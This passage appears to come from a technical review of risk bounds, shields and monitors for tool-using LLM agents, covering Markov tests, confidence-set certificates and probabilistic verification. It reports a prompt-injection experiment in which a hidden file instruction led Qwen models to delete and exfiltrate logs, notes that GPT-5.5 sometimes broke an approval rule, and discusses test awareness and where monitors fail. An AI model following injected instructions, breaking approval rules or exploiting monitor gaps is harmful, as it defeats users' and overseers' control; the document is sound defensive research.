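*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) presents TraceToChain, a program that learns a Markov chain from logs and tests it. TraceToChain describes each step by features such as the type of tool used, whether the step was a retry and any error code. It then groups similar steps into clusters, which become the states, and chooses the number of clusters by how well they separate. Every completed run ends in success or failure.

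The chain has to pass two tests. One uses AIC to compare it with a second-order chain, in which the next state can also depend on the previous one:

$$\Delta_{\text{AIC}} = -2(\ell_2 - \ell_1) + 2(k_2 - k_1).$$

Here $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ are the log-likelihoods of the first-order and second-order chains, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ are their numbers of parameters. The first-order chain passes if the result is positive. With five clusters and two ways to end, the first-order chain has 30 free probabilities and the second-order chain has 150. The extra history therefore counts against the first-order chain only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than 120.

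The other test, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, compares the chain's predicted completion times with the actual ones among successful runs. It measures the largest gap, at any step, between the predicted and actual shares of these runs that have finished. It can also reveal drift if the chance of finishing changes during a run.

The developers tried both tests on artificial logs for which they knew the right answer. All 30 sets of logs from a first-order chain passed. AIC rejected all 15 sets from a second-order process, but the comparison of completion times rejected none of them, so processes with quite different internal behaviour can evidently finish at similar times.

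They then built seven controlled sets of 400 runs, modelled on agent frameworks such as ReAct and AutoGPT. For each set, TraceToChain learned a chain from half the runs and predicted the probability that a run in the other half would succeed by each step. The largest error was 0.053. All seven chains passed, and the lowest $p$ value for completion times was 0.78, above the rejection threshold of 0.05.

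These runs were generated by Markov chains with noise added to the features, so passing was the correct result. The experiment shows that the tool can recover a chain when one exists, but not that real agents behave like chains. Raw runs from SWE-bench and the customer-service benchmark tau-bench have not yet been tested, because they first need consistent features for each step.

The tests are also poorly suited to rare harms. The comparison of completion times leaves out every run that ended in failure, which would include those that did harm. Even if all 200 held-out runs succeeded, the comparison could not reject a chain unless the gap was about 0.10 or more. An error of 0.053 is small for a success rate, but it is larger than the file agent's entire risk of 0.05.

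### Testing the environment's response

Baheri and Wei tested their MDP's assumption about the environment by checking, for each pair of abstract state and action, whether the distribution of next states depended on the previous state. They ran these tests on a simulated file system and a 7×7 grid where moves sometimes slip. Because they ran many tests, they limited the expected share of rejections that were false alarms to 5%. They also compared the largest L1 distance between next-state distributions after different histories with the level that this distance exceeded only 5% of the time when the histories were shuffled.

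| Model | History compared | Rows tested | Rows rejected | Largest distance | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Previous state | 160 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Grid | Previous state and action | 0 | – | – | – |
| File system | Previous state | 15 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| File system | Previous state and action | 16 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.51 |
| File system without confirmation predicate | Previous state | 7 | 4 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
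| File system without confirmation predicate | Previous state and action | 7 | 2 | 0.63 | 0.37 |

When Baheri and Wei deleted the predicate that records whether the agent has confirmation, the test rejected four of the seven testable rows. Gaining write access to the production folder is part of a route to harm only if it happens before confirmation. Without the predicate, access gained before confirmation and access gained after it can share an abstract state, even though their futures differ, and the previous state gives some indication of which occurred.

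The test only works on rows that the logs cover well. The agent that produced the file-system logs never took either of the two routes to harm, so the most dangerous rows went untested. Shuffled histories in the file system produced distances of up to about 0.20, so a real difference of that size could pass as noise even in the tested rows. Over the ten steps allowed, that difference would bring the error bound $T\eta/2$ to 1.

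### Why more history exhausts the data

Comparing longer histories should reveal more, but it divides the data into smaller groups. Suppose a model has 20 abstract states and six actions, and the logs contain 100,000 transitions spread evenly over the 120 state-action pairs. Each pair then has about 830 transitions. Splitting these by the previous state and action leaves about seven in each group, and going back one more step leaves most groups empty.

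The table shows the same effect. Adding the previous action left no row of the grid with enough data to test. In the file system without the confirmation predicate, it more than tripled the largest measured distance but halved the number of rejections.

Shi, Wan and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data*, propose a procedure for choosing how much history to include in the state of a decision process. They add one more step each time the test rejects the state as sufficient, and stop when it no longer does. If the test still rejects after many steps, they conclude that there is probably a hidden variable, in which case no fixed length of observed history is generally enough. But a test also stops rejecting when there is too little data, so an analyst using any procedure that adds history until a model passes could stop too early and accept a state that is still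 missing something.

Shi and colleagues use machine learning to avoid splitting the data into groups. One model predicts the next observation from the present state and action, and another predicts the previous state and action from the same inputs. Under the Markov assumption, the two models' errors should be uncorrelated. However, the proof assumes that the agent chooses its actions from the present state alone, which isn't true of a language model that rereads its transcript.

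### When a chain fails the test but still works

Dhodapkar and Pishori's five-level chain failed a chi-squared test of the Markov assumption, but they kept it because remembering the previous risk level did not improve their monitor. Remembering earlier levels did improve predictions of the next level, which were correct 75.3% of the time given only the present level, 81.6% given the previous level as well, and 83.6% given the previous two.

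The monitor's performance is a reasonable basis for keeping the chain as a monitor, but not for trusting its risk estimates. A monitor only has to put dangerous runs above a threshold and safe ones below it, so it can classify runs correctly even if its probabilities are wrong. Some of the dependence on earlier risk levels probably comes from the mix of tasks, since those levels help indicate whether the agent is sending messages or debugging code.

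Predictive accuracy can also mislead an analyst who is choosing predicates. When Dhodapkar and Pishori removed data sensitivity from the state, accuracy on the test runs rose from 74.0% to 80.9%. They still kept data sensitivity in the state because their definition of a violation depends on it. In the extreme case, a model with only one abstract state predicts the next state perfectly and passes every test of the Markov assumption, but it can't distinguish harmful behaviour from safe behaviour.

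### States judged by the agent's performance

Another way to judge a state is to give the agent nothing else and see whether it can still do its job. Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, replace the transcript with a short state that a program $\phi$ updates at every step:

$$s_t = \phi(s_{t-1}, o_t, a_{t-1}).$$

A language model proposes programs, and an evolutionary search favours those that need fewer tokens. A program qualifies if the agent keeps at least 90% of its original success rate, where $J$ is the expected success:

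$$J(\pi \circ \phi) \ge 0.9\, J(\pi_{\text{full}}).$$

In ALFWorld, a simulator of household tasks, one program for finding and moving objects records the agent's location, the places it has searched, what it is holding and which phase of the task it has reached. With this state, the agent succeeded in 96% of held-out tasks, compared with 100% with its full history, and the average input per step fell from 281 tokens to 82. Across ten families of tasks in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld and three rounds of evaluation, the success rate was 1.7 percentage points higher with the compact states (95% confidence interval −1.8 to +5.3). The search didn't find a compact state for ScienceWorld's tasks about forces, where the program kept something close to the recent history and used 5% more tokens than the full transcript.

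This approach is useful for finite models because the language model receives only the task instructions and the compact state. Nothing else in the transcript can influence its choices. If the state has finitely many possible values, the agent's memory is finite and explicitly declared, although the environment may still have memory of its own.

But the criterion measures only success, not harm. A program for a file agent that doesn't record whether the user has confirmed might complete more tasks than the original agent, because it doesn't wait for permission, and it would then meet the criterion. Chittepu and colleagues also consider a stricter criterion, which adds up the differences between the two agents' action probabilities over a run. They prove that this total limits the change in the success rate. The same argument should apply to the probability of harm, because harm is also a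 yes-or-no outcome. However, they consider such close matching impractical for language models whose internals are inaccessible.

An analyst could instead require that the harm rate not rise, but measuring the rate of a rare harm would take far more runs than the 47 held-out tasks in the largest ALFWorld family.

### What a passed test can miss

Baheri and Wei conclude that their test can refute a set of predicates but never certify one. A rejection points to a particular dependence in the logs. A pass may mean that there is no such dependence, that the logs contain too little data, or that the test compared the wrong part of the history.

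Testing whether history affects the probability of a rare harm takes a lot of data. If the probability of harm is 1% after one history and 2% after another, an analyst needs about 2,300 visits to the state after each history to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the history affects the probability of harm only when a trigger is present, and the trigger occurs in one run in 1,000, there is a 61% chance that 500 logged runs contain no example of it.

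Dependence across many steps of a run is hard to detect for another reason. An instruction at step 3 may affect a deletion at step 40 without changing the abstract states in between, so a test that checks only the previous step would miss the effect. GPT-5.5 showed this kind of dependence when it sometimes broke the approval rule after a long, unrelated conversation.

An analyst who keeps adding predicates until the model passes the test has fitted the states to one set of logs, so Baheri and Wei's guarantee no longer applies. They recommend choosing the predicates on one set of logs and computing the risk bound on another.

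No test can detect dependence on a fact that never varied in the logs. In logs from safety tests, the language model's awareness that it is being tested might never vary. OpenAI reports that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, and the UK AI Security Institute warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

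## Risk bounds that hold for every controller, and their experimental tests

When an analyst leaves the agent's choices unspecified, only the environment has to satisfy the Markov assumption. The analyst can then estimate how the environment responds to each tool call and compute the highest risk that any sequence of choices could cause. By contrast, *ProbGuard* models the agent and its environment together as one stochastic system.

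Baheri and Wei developed a risk bound for tool-using agents that holds for every controller. They use "controller" to mean whatever picks the actions, including the language model.

A risk bound that holds for every controller is informative only when something limits the agent's choices, because an agent that can take any action often has a maximum risk of 1.

### Shields

A *shield* is a filter between an agent and its tools. It lists the actions permitted in each abstract state and blocks the rest. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) explains that researchers first designed shields for settings where harm must never happen. Such a shield blocks every action that has any chance of leading to harm, so it may block most of what an agent needs to do. Later shields block an action only if it raises the risk by more than a set factor. But they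 judge each action separately, so an agent can take several permitted risks in a row and exceed the limit for the whole run.

Heck and colleagues also prove that a shield can't always keep the total risk within a limit and still let every safe policy run unchanged. Suppose a coin toss assigns an agent to one of two folders. In either folder it can ask the user, which is harmless, or delete everything, which always causes harm. The limit on total risk is 0.5. A policy that deletes only in the first folder meets the limit, and so does one that deletes only in the second. But if the shield permits deletion in both folders, it also permits a policy that always deletes, which has a risk of 1. The shield therefore has to block one of the two safe policies, because it can't determine from a single run what the agent would have done in the other folder.

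*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by making the agent divide a risk budget among the possible next states before it acts. An agent that assigns the whole budget to the first folder may delete only there. Baheri and Wei use a simpler shield, with a fixed list of permitted actions for each abstract state, and accept that it will block some safe policies.

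Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, proves that a filter acting before irreversible actions can enforce only rules whose violations show up after finitely many steps. Such a filter can't enforce the rule "a confirmation eventually follows every payment", because it would have to let the payment through before anyone knows whether the confirmation will come.

### What the environment has to be like

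Baheri and Wei make four assumptions:

1. The next abstract state depends only on the present abstract state and the action, whatever else is in the transcript.
2. Harm is irreversible, so the system never leaves an unsafe state.
3. The agent can always stop safely, using an action called HALT that hands control to a human.
4. The environment responds to an action in the same way whichever controller chose it.

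The first is the Markov assumption, applied only to the environment. The third assumption ensures that at least one shield always meets the risk limit, the one that permits only HALT. This assumption fails for an agent that has emptied a folder and not yet restored it. The fourth assumption lets a developer replace the language model without recomputing the bound. It rules out environments that adapt to a particular agent, such as a website that recognises one company's agents and shows them different pages.

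If the controller proposes a forbidden action, the surrounding program can stop the run or ask for another proposal. The theorem covers both responses because only actions the agent carries out change the environment.

### Confidence sets from ordinary logs

The environment's probabilities have to be estimated from logs, and the way agents produce logs can bias the estimates. Suppose an agent retries a tool call until it succeeds. If 10% of calls fail, the share of failures in each such log averages only about 5%, because the agent stops collecting data at the first success. Formulas that assume a fixed number of samples don't account for this.

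Baheri and Wei therefore set a sample budget $n$ for each pair of abstract state and action before looking at the logs. They use only the first $n$ recorded outcomes for that pair. If the logs contain fewer than $n$ outcomes, they treat the pair's probabilities as completely unknown, which makes the bound looser but keeps it valid.

For each pair that meets its budget, the true distribution should be close to the observed one. Baheri and Wei allow every distribution within an L1 distance of

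$$r = \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\ln\frac{(2^m-2)\,R}{\delta}},$$

where $m$ is the number of possible next states, $R$ the number of state-action pairs, and $1-\delta$ the confidence level. With three possible next states, 200 pairs, 95% confidence and 1,000 samples,

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{2}{1000}\ln\frac{6 \times 200}{0.05}} \approx 0.142.$$

The worst allowed distribution moves probability equal to at most half this radius, 0.071, from the safest next states to the riskiest. With 10,000 samples, the radius falls to 0.045 and the most probability that can be moved falls to 0.022.

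To bound the risk, the computer runs the usual recursion for an MDP but also picks the worst distribution at every step. If $D(s)$ is the set of permitted actions and $C(s,a)$ the set of allowed distributions, the bound for $k$ steps is

$$\bar p_k(s) = \max_{a \in D(s)}\; \max_{q \in C(s,a)} \sum_{s'} q(s')\,\bar p_{k-1}(s').$$

Suppose the file agent's request for confirmation is one of the 200 pairs, and that the frequencies in 1,000 samples match the true probabilities of 0.60 for staying unconfirmed, 0.38 for confirmation and 0.02 for harm. The worst distribution moves 0.071 of the probability from confirmation to harm, which raises the probability of harm per turn to 0.091. Over ten turns, the bound is 0.23, although the true risk is 0.05. With 10,000 samples the bound is 0.11, and lowering it to 0.06 would take about 315,000 samples of this pair alone.

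The bound is this loose partly because the L1 distance does not distinguish between rare and common outcomes. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues draw their samples from a simulator and compute a separate interval for each probability. For an outcome that occurred 20 times in 1,000 samples, the upper end of such an interval would be only about 0.04 at the same overall confidence.

### Why the bound covers every controller

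By the theorem, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the logs, the true risk of every controller that respects the shield is at most $\bar p_k(s)$, for every starting state $s$ and every number of steps $k$ up to the horizon. At 95% confidence, up to one set of logs in 20 could give an invalid bound.

The proof first shows that all the confidence sets are likely to contain the true distributions. Whether a visit counts towards the budget is decided before its outcome occurs, so the agent can't influence the sample by stopping early. A standard inequality then limits the chance that the observed frequency of any group of next states is far from its true probability. With $m$ next states there are $2^m-2$ groups to check, excluding the empty group and the full one, so three next states give six. Adding up these chances over all groups and pairs gives at most $\delta$.

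The rest is an induction on the number of steps. With no steps left, the real system's risk and the bound are both 1 in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere. Suppose the bound holds for $k-1$ steps. With $k$ steps left, a controller picks a permitted action, possibly at random or because of something early in the transcript. By the first assumption, once the action is picked, the transcript has no further influence on the next state. The risk after this action is therefore an average of later risks under the true distribution. This average can't exceed the maximum over all distributions in the confidence set, and choosing at random among permitted actions can't be riskier than always choosing the most dangerous one.

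The confidence sets don't depend on the shield, so an analyst can use the same logs to choose a shield and to certify it, as long as the predicates were fixed beforehand.

To choose a shield, Baheri and Wei's program starts by permitting every action, then forbids one at a time until the risk bound falls below the limit. It gives priority to actions that a competent agent would rarely need and whose removal reduces the risk a lot. It also tries to keep the goal reachable. The resulting shield always meets the risk limit, but a less restrictive one might too.

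### Testing the bound against a known risk

The first experiment used the 7×7 grid. Baheri and Wei knew its transition probabilities, so they could calculate the true worst case. The agent had 16 steps to get from one corner to the opposite one without entering a 3×3 unsafe block in the middle, and each move slipped with probability 0.16. Without a shield, the worst controller entered the block with probability close to 1.

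They set a risk limit of 0.10 and built a shield from 12,000 logged runs, with a budget of 672 samples per pair. The certificate, which is the computed upper bound on risk, was 0.072, and the true worst-case risk was 0.009. In tests of 40,000 runs each, an adversary playing the worst permitted policy entered the block at a rate of 0.010, while a competent agent and a random agent both had rates of 0.000. Recomputing the certificate for the same shield from 120,000 logged runs lowered it to 0.023.

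When a certificate is eight times as high as the true risk, the program keeps forbidding actions after the shield is already safe enough. This shield forbade 50.5% of the state-action pairs. It would have forbidden 25.5% if the method could have used all the logged samples, so about half of the restrictions came from discarding surplus samples to avoid biasing the statistics.

The second experiment tested the confidence level. Baheri and Wei drew 100 independent sets of logs at each of two sizes and built a new shield from each set.

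| Logged runs | Datasets with true risk within the certificate | Average certificate | Average true worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 100 of 100 | 0.076 | 0.002 |
| 12,000 | 100 of 100 | 0.074 | 0.008 |

The true risk was also below the limit of 0.10 every time. The theorem guarantees this only 95% of the time, so the method is more cautious than it needs to be. With more logs, the true risk rose because the confidence sets narrowed and the program forbade fewer actions. These experiments confirm the statistics and the code, but they don't test the four assumptions, which the grid satisfies by construction.

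### A harm that never appeared in the logs

The file-system sandbox is a more realistic test of an agent. The agent's task is to write to a production folder after getting confirmation, and its tools can read, write, delete, send files and change permissions. The agent can do harm by giving itself write access to production before confirmation and then writing or deleting there, or by deleting files elsewhere and then sending data out. The logs came from 4,000 runs of a competent scripted agent that never did either of these.

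Baheri and Wei built five shields from these logs and tested each against an adversary. The results are averages over 200 repetitions.

| Shield | Certified risk | Risk with an adversary | State-action pairs forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated probabilities treated as exact | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| Certificate for the logging agent only | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| Forbids any pair seen fewer than 10 times | None | 0 | 80.2% |
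| Bayesian estimate | 0 | 0 | 8.3% |
| Worst case over the confidence sets | 0 | 0 | 4.2% |

The first shield, called the plug-in model, gave unseen harms a probability of zero. It certified zero risk and forbade nothing, and the adversary did harm in every repetition. The worst-case method treats an action with too little data as completely unknown. If harm is a possible outcome of such an action, the recursion sets the probability of harm to one, and the program forbids the action. This did not hinder the competent agent, which succeeded in 99% of runs behind each of the five shields.

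Hamel-De le Court and colleagues found a milder version of the same failure in a media-streaming task, a grid world and a Pacman game. Shields that treated estimated probabilities as exact often missed the required safety level when built from a small or moderate number of samples. Their own shields, which allow for uncertainty in the estimates, met it. With very few samples, their method sometimes could not construct a shield because no policy could be proved safe enough.

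### Language models behind one shield

In the third experiment, Baheri and Wei tested seven controllers with the same shield, which was built from the scripted agent's logs. The controllers were the scripted agent and three Qwen2.5 language models, each at two temperatures. In 39 of each controller's 150 runs, the first file contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and email them out. When the shield blocked a language model's action, the program asked the model for another, and it ended the run after four blocked actions in a row.

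The rate of unsafe runs ranged from 0 to 84.7% without the shield, and none of the 1,050 runs with the shield was unsafe. The table gives the results for five of the controllers.

| Controller | Unsafe without shield | Unsafe with shield | Success without shield | Success with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agent | 0% | 0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, temperature 0 | 70.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
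| Qwen2.5 3B, temperature 0 | 78.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, temperature 0 | 20.7% | 0% | 55.3% | 55.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, temperature 1 | 21.3% | 0% | 59.3% | 59.3% |

At temperature 0, the 7B model did harm only when attacked, but the attack worked in 31 of 39 runs. The shield stopped all of these attacks by blocking only the injected deletions. The 3B model tended to change permissions before it had confirmation. When the shield blocked that call and the program prompted it again, the model often went back to get the confirmation, so its success rate rose. The 1.5B model made the same mistake at temperature 0 and never recovered.

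Ray points out that blocking an action changes what an agent proposes next, so tests without a shield may not predict how the agent behaves with one. This doesn't affect the safety bound, which covers every possible response to being blocked. But it means developers have to measure task success with the shield in place.

None of the 1,050 runs caused harm, which gives an upper limit of 0.29% on the average rate of unsafe runs, at 95% confidence. The runs test the software more than the statistics, because a certified risk of zero means that no permitted action could lead to harm if the model of the sandbox was right. The test was also fairly easy, because the language models had only 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and could reply only with the name of a tool, and there was only one fixed attack. The bound holds in theory for a language model of any strength, but a stronger one may in practice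 be better at finding actions or side effects that the analyst left out of the sandbox model.

### When the facts themselves are uncertain

Baheri and Wei's shield must identify the agent's current abstract state. Some predicates, such as "the agent has write access", are simple to check, but others require judgement. Ray gives the example of an assistant that may not email personal data to unapproved recipients. Detecting personal data in a message usually requires a classifier, which will sometimes be wrong.

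*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by Google DeepMind, bounds the risk of an action when such facts are only probable. In one example, an agent tries to send an outside service a request that draws on two messages. A classifier gives a probability of 0.45 that the first contains confidential information and 0.25 that the second does. A monitor that applies a threshold of 0.5 to each probability treats both messages as harmless and allows the request.

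The chance that at least one message is confidential is higher than either figure. If the two facts are independent, it is

$$1-(1-0.45)(1-0.25) \approx 0.59.$$

But the facts may not be independent. If they never occur together, the probability is $0.45+0.25=0.70$, and if the second occurs only when the first does, it is 0.45. A monitor with no information about how the facts are related has to use 0.70 to be sound.

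Assuming independence can be much more dangerous when harm requires several failures. Suppose a redaction tool misses confidential data with probability 0.1 and an agent runs it twice on the same file. If the runs are independent, both fail with probability 0.01. If the tool misses the same passage each time, the probability is still 0.1.

To find the worst case for a whole run, Solko-Breslin and colleagues record how each tool call affects the facts. For example, a merged file is sensitive if either source was, and a redacted file is sensitive if the original was and the redaction failed. They then look for the joint distribution over the facts that matches each fact's known probability and makes a violation most likely. This is a linear program with one variable for each combination of facts. Six facts give 64 combinations, but 50 give about $10^{15}$, far too many to handle before each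 tool call.

Their faster method keeps only the probability of each fact and of each pair of facts. For 50 facts, this means 1,326 numbers instead of $10^{15}$. The method finds the highest probability of a violation among all sets of these numbers that meet certain conditions, which every real distribution satisfies. The computed maximum is never too low, because the true distribution always meets the conditions, but it can be too high, because some sets of numbers meet them without coming from any real distribution.

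The tests of the method covered 197 sequences of shell commands from the Intercode benchmark and 377 agent runs from ATBench, leaving out runs too complex to solve exactly. A violation was any run whose exact worst-case risk exceeded a threshold of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. The method blocked every violation, and at least 98.3% of the actions it blocked were violations. It took an average of 0.2 seconds on Intercode and 0.3 seconds on ATBench. At the 0.2 threshold, a method that assumed independence blocked only 60.0% of the violations on Intercode and 88.4% on ATBench.

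The method was guaranteed to block every violation here, since a sound bound can't fall below the exact worst case. It also blocked little else, which is the more informative result because it shows that the fast calculation agrees closely with the exact one. The experiment doesn't measure how often real agents leak data, because Solko-Breslin and colleagues generated the classifier probabilities at random and added the data-sharing step to the Intercode runs themselves.

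On long runs, the bound can approach 1 even if every individual risk is small. If an agent merges 50 files and each is sensitive with probability 0.02, the worst-case probability of merging at least one sensitive file is $50 \times 0.02 = 1$, compared with 0.64 under independence. The analyst can lower the bound by supplying known correlations. For example, specifying that sensitive files tend to occur together rules out the worst case, in which every run has exactly one sensitive file.

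The method needs a rule for how each tool passes on sensitive data, and Solko-Breslin and colleagues acknowledge that no one can write such rules in advance for agents that create their own scripts. They also assume that attackers can't change the tools' failure rates. This is a strong assumption for a classifier that reads outside text, because an attacker can word a message to evade it.

### Guarantees that shrink with every step

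Solko-Breslin and colleagues compute the risk of a proposed action from what has already happened, while Baheri and Wei consider what could happen up to the horizon. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, also look ahead, but for an agent that can't observe its state directly, such as an aircraft that uses a camera to follow the centre line of a runway. They know how the system moves but have to estimate how often the camera software misreads each state, using labelled images.

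Their shield keeps track of every probability distribution over states that fits the observations so far. Suppose an action is safe only in state 1, and after the latest image the probability of being in state 1 lies between 0.54 and 0.87. The shield permits the action only if the lower figure reaches a threshold $\beta$. If a safe action keeps the system safe for the next step with probability at least $\gamma$, the guaranteed probability of staying safe for $H$ steps is

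$$(\beta\gamma)^H.$$

Scarbro and Mangal compared this guarantee with simulated runs. In their models, $\gamma = 1$, so the guarantee is $\beta^H$. A run is "stuck" if the shield blocks every action.

| Task | $\beta$ | Steps | Guaranteed probability of no failure | Measured share without failure | Share of runs stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runway | 0.85 | 20 | 0.04 | 0.57 | 0.12 |
| Runway | 0.95 | 20 | 0.36 | 0.66 | 0.27 |
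| Obstacle course | 0.85 | 25 | 0.02 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Obstacle course | 0.95 | 25 | 0.28 | 0.94 | 0.81 |

The guarantee held in every case but was far below the measured results, because it includes the full allowance for error at every step, even when the system is far from danger. A 95% guarantee over 20 steps would require $\beta \approx 0.997$, and the shield would probably then block almost everything. Baheri and Wei's recursion avoids much of this gap because a step adds to the bound only if some possible outcome leads towards harm. However, their method assumes that the shield always has the correct abstract state.

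Tracking every possible distribution also takes a lot of computation. Scarbro and Mangal could run their full method on models with 16 and 50 states but not on those with 82 and 344.

### What the analyst still has to get right

Baheri and Wei's certificate requires the predicates to capture everything that affects the environment's response. If they nearly do, widening the confidence sets covers the difference, and a test on the logs can detect some cases where they don't. The predicates also have to define harm correctly. An agent can leak data through a channel that no predicate covers without entering the unsafe set, so its certified risk can be zero.

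The certified risk depends heavily on which outcomes the analyst lists as possible for each action. Suppose an agent reads files for ten steps, and reading has never led directly to harm in 1,000 logged samples. If the analyst leaves harm off the list for reading, the certified risk is 0. If the analyst includes it as one of three possible outcomes, harm has a probability of 0.071 at each step under the worst distribution, and the ten-step bound is 0.52. Both figures are consistent with the same logs, so a low certified risk may depend mainly on the analyst's claim that certain actions are harmless.

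An analyst can't tell from logs alone whether an outcome belongs on the list. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues note that an outcome may be possible no matter how many samples fail to show it. A common remedy is to assume that every possible outcome has some minimum probability, but ruling out rare outcomes this way takes very many samples. For rare harms, the analyst therefore needs other evidence, such as the tool's source code or permissions.

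Finally, the environment must behave in deployment as it did when the agent produced the logs. An update to a tool can change its failure rate, and a new permission can make new outcomes possible. The bound covers a hidden instruction in a file, because the instruction changes only which action the language model picks. But if an attacker replaces the tool that checks for confirmation, the environment itself has changed and the certificate no longer applies.
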